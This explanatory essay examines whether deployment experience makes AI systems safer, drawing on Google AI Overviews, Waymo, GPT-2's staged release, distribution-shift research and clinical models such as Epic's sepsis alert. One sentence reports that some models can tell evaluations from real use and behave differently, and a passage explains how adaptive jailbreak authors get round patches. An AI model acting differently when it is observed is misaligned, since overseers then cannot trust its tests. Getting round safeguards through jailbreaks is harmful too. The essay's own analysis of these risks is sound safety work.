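# How AI systems hold up or fail in real use, and whether deployment experience makes them safer

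## What it means for deployment to improve safety

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release, but some systems then fail with users, settings or requests that the tests did not cover. Many developers see these failures as harmful but also as a way to learn how to make systems safer. They release systems in stages, increasing capability or access each time, and use what they observe at each stage to make the next one safer. This practice is called iterative deployment.

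Google's AI Overviews illustrate most of what it means for deployment to improve safety. In May 2024 Google began showing these short machine-written answers above the ordinary search results to everyone in the United States. Within weeks people were sharing an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" and another, drawn from a discussion forum, that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. Google explained in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that it had tested the feature extensively on samples of typical queries and on a share of live search traffic. But practically nobody had ever asked about eating rocks, and one of the few websites that covered the subject belonged to a geological software firm that had republished a satirical article. Google made more than a dozen changes, including suppressing overviews for nonsensical queries and limiting the use of satire and of forum posts that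 could mislead.

Google also wrote that it works on broad classes of queries rather than only fixing them one by one. In January 2026, after a Guardian investigation, it removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range of liver tests. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, slightly different wordings such as "lft reference range" still produced one. Google replied that its clinicians had found much of the disputed information accurate. Google had thus found faults through use and repaired them, but a year and a half later the same product had faults of another kind, and the repair looked narrow. It is easier to establish that such repairs were made than whether people end up safer after a sequence like this, or how anyone could tell.

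### From training to update

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model's outputs fit examples. For a hospital's risk model, the examples are past patients and their outcomes. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, is first trained to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Developers then train it further to answer usefully and refuse dangerous requests. They test it, add filters and usage rules, and release it, sometimes to a small group first.

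After release, a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed until the developer changes them, so it learns nothing lasting from conversations alone. Someone has to read the logs or complaints, decide that something is wrong, and ship an update. A patch is an update made after release to remove a known failure, and it can change the model, a filter around it, or the rules for its use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that developers increasingly combine safeguards at several stages to limit the damage when one fails. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to know which safeguard prevented a failure.

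Failures often begin with distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, distribution shift occurs when a model trained on X-rays from one hospital's scanners is used at a hospital with another make of scanner. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by chance or because of an attacker. A speech recogniser that still works beside a running tap is robust to that noise but may fail on an unfamiliar accent.

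An edge case is a situation so rare that testing contained few or no examples of it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and added to the congestion. Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about regional outages.

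A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for a poison recipe presented as a scene in a novel. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent booking a trip searches, compares options, fills in forms and pays, so its mistakes can be actions, which are harder to undo than a wrong sentence.

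### Accidents and attackers

The author of a jailbreak may study a patch and look for what it missed, a problem Waymo did not face with its update for power cuts. Suppose that 100 different inputs lead a model to the same harmful answer, and a patch blocks 99 of them. If users stumble on these inputs at random and equally often, harm falls by 99 percent. If an attacker can keep trying until they find the last one, harm may hardly fall, though the patch still helps somewhat by making the search take longer.

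The same patch can therefore work well in ordinary use but poorly against an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to the defence. To test for both, a tester needs a fresh sample of ordinary use and a group of people who know about the patch and are trying to get round it. Real episodes mix ordinary use with attacks. In May 2024, for example, Google saw rare but sincere queries and also new searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results".

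### The claim in five steps

"Deployment improves safety" packs several claims together:

1. Use exposes a failure.
2. Someone notices it.
3. The developer makes a fix.
4. The fix holds, without breaking something else.
5. The lesson carries over to later systems and to other developers.

Losses compound along such a chain. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of failures got through each of the five steps, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would become lessons that protect anyone beyond the first system's users. A chain that stops early can still be useful, since a lasting fix helps those users even if no other developer hears of it.

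Each step needs its own evidence. For exposure, there has to be reason to think that reasonable testing would have missed the failure, not just that it appeared in use. Otherwise, another month of laboratory testing would have spared users the failure. The rocks question meets this standard fairly well, but a question about normal liver results meets it less well because any list of common health searches might include it. A newer reason to expect surprises after release is that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

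Judging how well a developer notices failures requires estimating how many go unreported, for example by auditing randomly chosen outputs. Google wrote that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure leaves out violations Google didn't find and wrong answers that don't break the policy. Reports of failures can also be false, and Google complained of many faked screenshots.

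Who holds the records also matters. Waymo's first account of the power cut mentioned response delays "in some cases". City officials later cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

Fixes are the easiest thing to document because developers announce them. A fair count would also include the failures developers left unfixed and how long each fix took. To show that a fix holds, someone has to retry the prompt that caused the failure, reword it, test again some months later, and check that what worked before still works. A regression is a failure that an update introduces or brings back.

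Carry-over is the hardest to show, because it requires evidence that a lesson prevented a failure that a later system, or another company's, would otherwise have had. Lessons can also go out of date. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They worked in smaller outages, but they helped to block the streets when the fleet was larger and a larger outage occurred.

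### Why a falling count is not enough

The number of reported failures is the product of how often people use a system, how often it fails per use, and what share of failures they report. If a system has 10 million uses a month and fails once in 10,000 uses, it fails 1,000 times, and users who report 5 percent of failures file 50 reports. If users tire of complaining and report only 2 percent, the count drops to 20, although the system is no safer. If use instead triples while the failure rate halves, and users still report 5 percent, the count rises to 75, although each use is twice as safe. Waymo's exposure is changing as it expands to 15 US cities and beyond, and its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

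The kind of use can change as well as the amount. When Google stops showing AI overviews for awkward queries, wrong overviews become rarer because the system answers fewer hard questions. That may well be the right fix, but it does not mean the system handles those questions better. Tests also change, so this year's score may not be comparable with last year's.

The most common gap is the lack of a comparison group. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times and found that AI Overviews answered 85 percent correctly with Gemini 2 and 91 percent with Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates the two measurements to October and the following February. Google said the study had "serious holes". Even if the figures are accurate, the gain can't be attributed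 to lessons from use, because Google had changed the underlying model in between, and a more capable model might have scored higher without those lessons. To separate the two effects, Google would have to run the old and new models with and without the fixes prompted by use, or give an update to a random half of users first.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Among correct answers, the share that the linked sources did not support rose from 37 to 56 percent. That means answers that were both correct and supported by their sources fell from about 54 percent of all answers to about 40 percent.

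### Where the claim comes from

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared it could be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model with 1.5 billion in November. The plan developed along the way. OpenAI began by withholding the model and started to speak of a "staged release" in May, MIT Technology Review reported.

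*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. The company wanted to study each version before releasing a larger one, and to give everybody else time to prepare. It monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no clear sharing of malicious code. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The score rose only from 6.72 to 6.91 out of 10 between the two largest versions, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training on extremist material could make GPT-2 produce propaganda.

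This is thin evidence for the five steps. The monitoring covered places where amateurs talk, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that state-level groups are much harder to observe. Finding little misuse is about equally consistent with a harmless model, a precaution that worked, and misuse that the monitoring missed. Much of what OpenAI learned also came from its research partners, some of whom had access to the full model before the public did, which supports controlled access more than general release. The delay had limits too, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A staged release also depends on preventing the model from leaking. In 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion began with hosted access only, and its parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

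OpenAI made the stronger claim in March 2022, after outside developers had been building on GPT-3, a larger successor, through its servers for nearly two years. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says deployment had enriched the company's understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone". For example, OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. Both had been less prominent than influence operations in its first risk assessments.

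The most instructive case, described in a footnote, is OpenAI's cap on the length of text its models would produce. OpenAI introduced the cap because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then deliberately tested longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. The company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. In this case, experience exposed a faulty safeguard rather than a faulty model.

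OpenAI admitted other shortcomings. It had filtered GPT-3's training data too lightly, and it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also reported that tools it had built to detect forbidden content now helped to clean training data for later models. But the post gives no rate of misuse before and after any fix, and no comparison with "research alone". It makes a good case that use exposes failures and that OpenAI noticed some of them, but it offers very little evidence on whether the fixes worked.

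The claim has since become doctrine at OpenAI. In April 2023 Greg Brockman, its president, called for "early and frequent contact with reality" (quoted in Willison, 2023) and suggested releasing a near-continuous series of slightly better models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, though it grants that older insights are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. How far they apply to much stronger systems is a separate dispute. The document also now attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap.

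Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and co-written the 2022 post, objected that the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, and that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be like that.

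The claim that deployment improves safety comes mainly from developers, which profit from release, hold the logs and pick the examples. The claim may still be true, and some of the examples are unflattering to OpenAI, but outside checks are more valuable as a result. Developers usually set the terms for those checks. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners required them to submit manuscripts 30 days before publication and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it for sharing unflattering results.

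## Why accuracy falls when conditions change

Distribution shift causes many of the failures that appear in real use. It can take three basic forms, which need different fixes. A change in which answers are correct is much harder to notice than a change in the inputs.

### Three forms of shift

Let x stand for what a system receives, such as a photograph or an email, and y for the correct answer, such as "fox" or "spam". P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and P(y|x) is the probability that an answer is correct for a given input. Any of these can change after release:

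- The inputs change, P(x), while the correct answer for each input stays the same. A wildlife camera moves to a new forest with different trees in the background, but a fox is still a fox. Researchers call this covariate shift.
- The frequency of the outcomes changes, P(y), while each outcome looks as it did before. Spam doubles in December, but the individual messages read the same. This is label shift.
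- The relation between input and outcome changes, P(y|x). A shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and its chatbot goes on answering "30 days" to the same question. This is concept shift.

Real changes often mix these forms, since the new forest may also have fewer foxes.

Label shift can make most of a detector's alarms false even though the detector tells positive and negative cases apart as well as before. Suppose it catches 90 percent of positive cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 percent of negative ones (its specificity). Among 1,000 cases of which 200 are positive, it raises 180 true alarms. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 800 negatives, which adds 80 false alarms, so about 69 percent of its alarms are right. This share is called precision. If only 20 cases in 1,000 are positive, the same detector raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, and its precision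 is about 16 percent. With p for the share of positive cases, the general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The detector's overall accuracy is 90 percent in both places, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see no change. However, the people answering the alarms would find that about five in six are false.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of fall in models that sort users' requests by intent. The models answered only when they seemed reliable enough to meet a target precision of 90 percent. Requests that fitted no available category made up 6.25 percent of the original pool. When the researchers raised that share to 30 percent, precision fell to 75.3 percent. Correcting for the exact new frequencies raised precision to 93.5 percent, but the models then answered only 45.5 percent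 of requests. With estimated frequencies, they answered 68.7 percent of requests at a precision of 86.7 percent. Label shift can therefore be corrected if someone knows roughly how the frequencies have changed, but the correction leaves more requests unanswered.

### Shortcuts

Covariate shift does the most harm when a model has learned to rely on the wrong cues, a problem known as shortcut learning. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the answer in the training data, even if the cue is otherwise unrelated to the answer. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a model can score well by recognising grass, and it will then struggle with a cow on a beach. An ordinary test does not reveal the problem because developers usually take the test photographs from the same collection, where most cows also stand on grass.

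A model can use the source of its data as a shortcut. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe an experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which a model learned to tell which collection an image came from. They also describe a model that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. At first, staff at one site choose notes that are likely to contain such mentions. The model can then learn to treat that site's habitual acronyms as a sign of substance abuse.

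Tan and colleagues split the resulting prediction into two parts:

P(y | cue) = sum over sites of P(y | site) × P(site | cue)

Suppose that 60 percent of the first site's training notes mention substance abuse, but only 10 percent do once the site sends all its notes. If a note contains no other clue, a model that recognises the site will still estimate a 60 percent chance that the note mentions substance abuse. The model recognises the site just as well in the new notes, so the error persists. Collecting data from more places can therefore make a model worse if the places differ in how common the outcome is.

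In their tests, removing the link between source and outcome from the training data still worked well compared with more elaborate methods. But a developer has to know which link to remove. Tan and colleagues consider identifying the shift mathematically intractable if nobody recorded the source and nothing in the data can serve as a proxy for it.

### Rebuilding a famous test

The best-known measurements of how much small shifts reduce accuracy come from image classifiers. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the field's standard test for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps behind the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave paid online workers the same instructions for checking them,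 and kept 10,000. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, though chance alone should have moved it by only about one. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent, a loss the researchers equate to about five years of progress.

One suspicion was that researchers had, over the years, tuned their models to the old test photographs. In that case later models, which had gone through more tuning, should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. They gained slightly more. Across the models, the results closely followed this line:

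new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Each point gained on the old test thus brought 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The choice of photographs mattered more. Recht and colleagues had recorded what share of workers picked each photograph as an example of its category. Average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test when they kept only the photographs with the highest shares, and 11.8 points lower when they tried to match the original test's mix of shares. All these photographs came from the same pool and had correct labels.

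That matching step was flawed because Recht and colleagues estimated the shares from as few as ten workers per photograph, and the Flickr pool contained many doubtful photographs, some of which scored well by luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers and found average shares of 85.2 percent for the old set and 80.7 percent for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that models fail on new data of equal difficulty, but it is still good evidence that a detail in how test cases are selected can move a score by more than ten points.

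### Accuracy on the line

ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet only by accident, whereas the WILDS benchmark was built around shifts that arise in real applications. In one of its tests, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and are scored by their accuracy in the region where they do worst. Another test uses wildlife photographs from camera locations that were not in the training data, and a third uses tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

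Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy under shift on three of the WILDS tests and several others. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For many shifts the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. Both a and b differ from shift to shift. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, for example, models with ordinary accuracies of 90 and 95 percent would reach about 80 and 87 percent under the shift.

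The table gives some results from Miller and colleagues. R² measures how well a line fits, with 1 for a perfect fit. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories.

| Test under shift | What differs from the training data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| WILDS satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
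| WILDS wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| WILDS wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise | Noise unrelated to the image | 0.44 |

Where ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift have a linear relationship, improving the first reliably improves the second, though a gap usually remains between them. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind affected both accuracies but not the relationship between them. A new release may therefore cope better with unfamiliar conditions simply because its ordinary accuracy is higher.

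Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They call it effective robustness, and it is the distance by which a model lies above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In this formula, acc₁(f) is the ordinary accuracy of model f, acc₂(f) is its accuracy under shift, and β gives the accuracy under shift that the line predicts. On the ImageNetV2 line from 2019, a model with 80 percent ordinary accuracy should reach 68.6 percent on the new test. If it reaches 71 percent instead, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

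Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models in 213 conditions. Most techniques for making models robust to artificial changes, such as blur or noise, did little against naturally occurring ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but the gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories rather than the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points more accurate on the changed images than its standard test accuracy predicted, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above prediction. A large dataset did not always help. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one was 1.1 points above prediction and the other 0.23 points below.

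A model above the line is also not necessarily useful. Training against tiny adversarial changes to the pixels put models an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for one common model design, it lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points, because it reduced ordinary accuracy so much.

Miller and colleagues offer a plausible reason why varied data helps only sometimes. Models first trained on ImageNet did better on both the satellite and the wildlife tests. On the satellite images, the relation between their accuracy in familiar and new conditions was the same as for other models, but on the wildlife photographs it was different. ImageNet shows scenes from many viewpoints, which may help with a camera in a new position but not with satellite images, which all look straight down. If this conjecture is right, extra data makes a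 model more robust mainly when it varies in the same ways as the conditions of use.

The linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift has important exceptions. Among models that scored 95 percent on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. An ordinary test would hardly have helped a developer choose between them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can even reverse when training data contains errors and irrelevant features, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

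Miller and colleagues also proved, in a simple mathematical model, that classifiers' accuracies before and after a shift fall near a line when the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers. Deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input features. The pattern can break down completely if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. Results on natural shifts therefore give little reassurance about jailbreaks, because attackers adapt them to the model.

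### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Those experiments used image classifiers, most of them from 2021 or earlier. Today's language models train on far more varied data and rarely fail easy questions, but they still fail some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of several leading models got wrong, then added close variants, for example by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. The test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all, and they gave each question six times to 18 models.

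The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly in four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8 percent on that score, ranging from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of that fall is arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2 percent of single tries, so if its failures were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because it failed mostly on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, such consistent failures caused roughly half of the shortfall, and answers that varied between tries caused the other half.

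The failures were also narrow. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three questions in only 11 of 324 tries combined. A user's report of a wrong answer can therefore help a developer find one weakness but give few clues about others.

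About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already failed, so these numbers do not show how often models fail in everyday use. A single person answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 percent of the time, but the researchers did not measure how often people would get all 16 answers right. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions, so the weaknesses were not limited to the models used to choose the questions.

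### What monitoring can notice

Developers can train a model to withstand shifts, but they need some idea of which shifts to expect. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that prepares for the worst case among all conditions within a chosen distance of the training data. Too small a distance may leave out the conditions that the model will meet, while too large a distance makes the model perform worse because it guards against conditions that never arise. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible with no information about the shift. Deployment can supply that information if somebody monitors the system.

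Changes in the inputs are the easiest to catch, because a monitor can compare new inputs with old ones without knowing the correct answers. In one simulation in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), the data changed after 4,000 ordinary cases, and a new method detected 90 percent of such changes within 72 further cases, while an earlier method needed 245. Faster detection usually means lower sensitivity. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that monitors for satellite and aerial images detected shifts more often when they compared larger batches, which take longer to collect.

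Many changes in the inputs are harmless, so a monitor that reports every change will raise false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to detect only harmful changes in models that make predictions from tables of data. The method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new cases while staying correct on old cases with known answers. If the model can do both easily, the new cases probably lie outside what it has learned. The method matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts and handled harmless ones better. Its mathematical guarantee of detection covers only extreme shifts, and the condition required for that guarantee did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers estimated it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses agreement between different models to predict their accuracy, which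 can work when the models' accuracy on new data has a linear relationship with their accuracy on old data.

None of these methods can detect a pure change in P(y|x). Unlabelled data contains only inputs, so everything a monitor can calculate from it, including the model's answers, its confidence and its agreement with other models, depends on those inputs. If P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of these quantities, however many answers have become wrong. After the shop shortens its return period, customers ask the same questions and the chatbot gives the same answer with the same confidence, so only someone who knows the new policy can tell that the answer is wrong.

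Detecting such a change requires labelled cases, whose correct answers are known, and there are usually few of them. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning a small fraction of their models' confident, correct answers into errors. Their monitor received labels for 5 percent of requests. When the change affected 2.5 percent of answers, the monitor detected it within 2,000 requests only 11.3 percent of the time. Only about 100 of those requests would be labelled, and the change would add at most two or three errors among them, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A developer who paid for more labels would notice the change sooner.

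The change can be hard to correct even after it is detected. When it affected 5 percent of answers, recalibrating with fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3 percent, but the models then answered only 51.7 percent of requests. When it affected 10 percent of answers, the models answered no requests after recalibration.

Labels also help distinguish concept shift from label shift. In the detector example, precision fell from 69 to 16 percent while sensitivity and specificity both stayed at 90 percent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) proposes monitoring sensitivity and specificity because a change in P(y) alone leaves them the same on average. Sensitivity is slow to estimate when positives are rare. If 2 percent of cases are positive, 1,000 labelled cases contain only about 20 that can be used to estimate it.

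In some uses, the true outcomes arrive too late for a monitor to catch a fall in accuracy promptly. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated classifier whose precision fell from 78.3 to 67.8 percent over 11 steps, while tests on its most important inputs found no significant change. A monitor with immediate access to the true outcomes could raise an alarm once precision had dropped by more than 5 percent. The alarm lagged by several steps when the outcomes arrived a week late, and never sounded during the 20-step simulation when they arrived a month or a year late. For mental-health outcomes, a year is arguably the most realistic delay.

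## Clinical prediction models after release

A hospital that uses a model to predict an illness soon learns which patients fell ill. Researchers can compare predictions with outcomes for thousands of patients, so medicine offers some of the best field evidence on deployed AI. The comparison is harder to interpret once doctors act on the predictions.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

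Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the Epic model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

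With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of them. The model picked out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients flagged. Epic replied that the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, TechTarget reported. That is a fair standard, but judging the model by it means counting only those 183 patients.

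Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient had it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by picking up that suspicion while giving little useful warning. The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

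### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. After each health system switched to the new version, the old one kept running without sending alerts, so both versions scored the same patients. Most claims about improvement after release lack this kind of comparison.

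| Range across the four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the threshold catches 60 percent of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model was better than the original at every site and every threshold. It still produced mostly false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that sepsis followed within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The accuracy figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

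The revised sepsis model's measured accuracy depends considerably on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the model at three hospitals around Boston, without local tuning and before staff could see its alerts. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Checking whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

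The usual evaluation method makes sepsis models look more accurate than they are because it ignores early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Most other patients go home within hours, which also leaves little time for false alarms. Hospitals often mute further alerts for a while to reduce the burden on staff, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

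The better version has also spread slowly. In August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original three years after Epic released the replacement.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An accurate model can still fail to help. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to Fudzilla. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Google had built a model to read such photographs, and Google researchers followed the model's use in eleven clinics.

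Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the model. The model rejected photographs below a set quality, a sensible precaution because a guess from a blurred picture could be dangerous. But clinics with limited equipment and time produced many poor photographs, and when the model rejected one, the nurse had no result to give the patient. Slow internet connections also caused delays. Neither problem had been present in laboratory tests of the model's accuracy.

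*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model remained accurate in Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

The fieldwork by Beede and colleagues is good evidence that use exposes failures that an accuracy test misses. It is weaker evidence for releasing a product widely to find such failures, because eleven clinics were enough to reveal them and the researchers recommend this kind of fieldwork before widespread deployment.

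### How fast accuracy fades

Some clinical models lose performance slowly. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong trained the same kind of model on intensive-care patients from each year between 2008 and 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, which was 0.026 lower than the 0.878 of the version trained on 2017 data.

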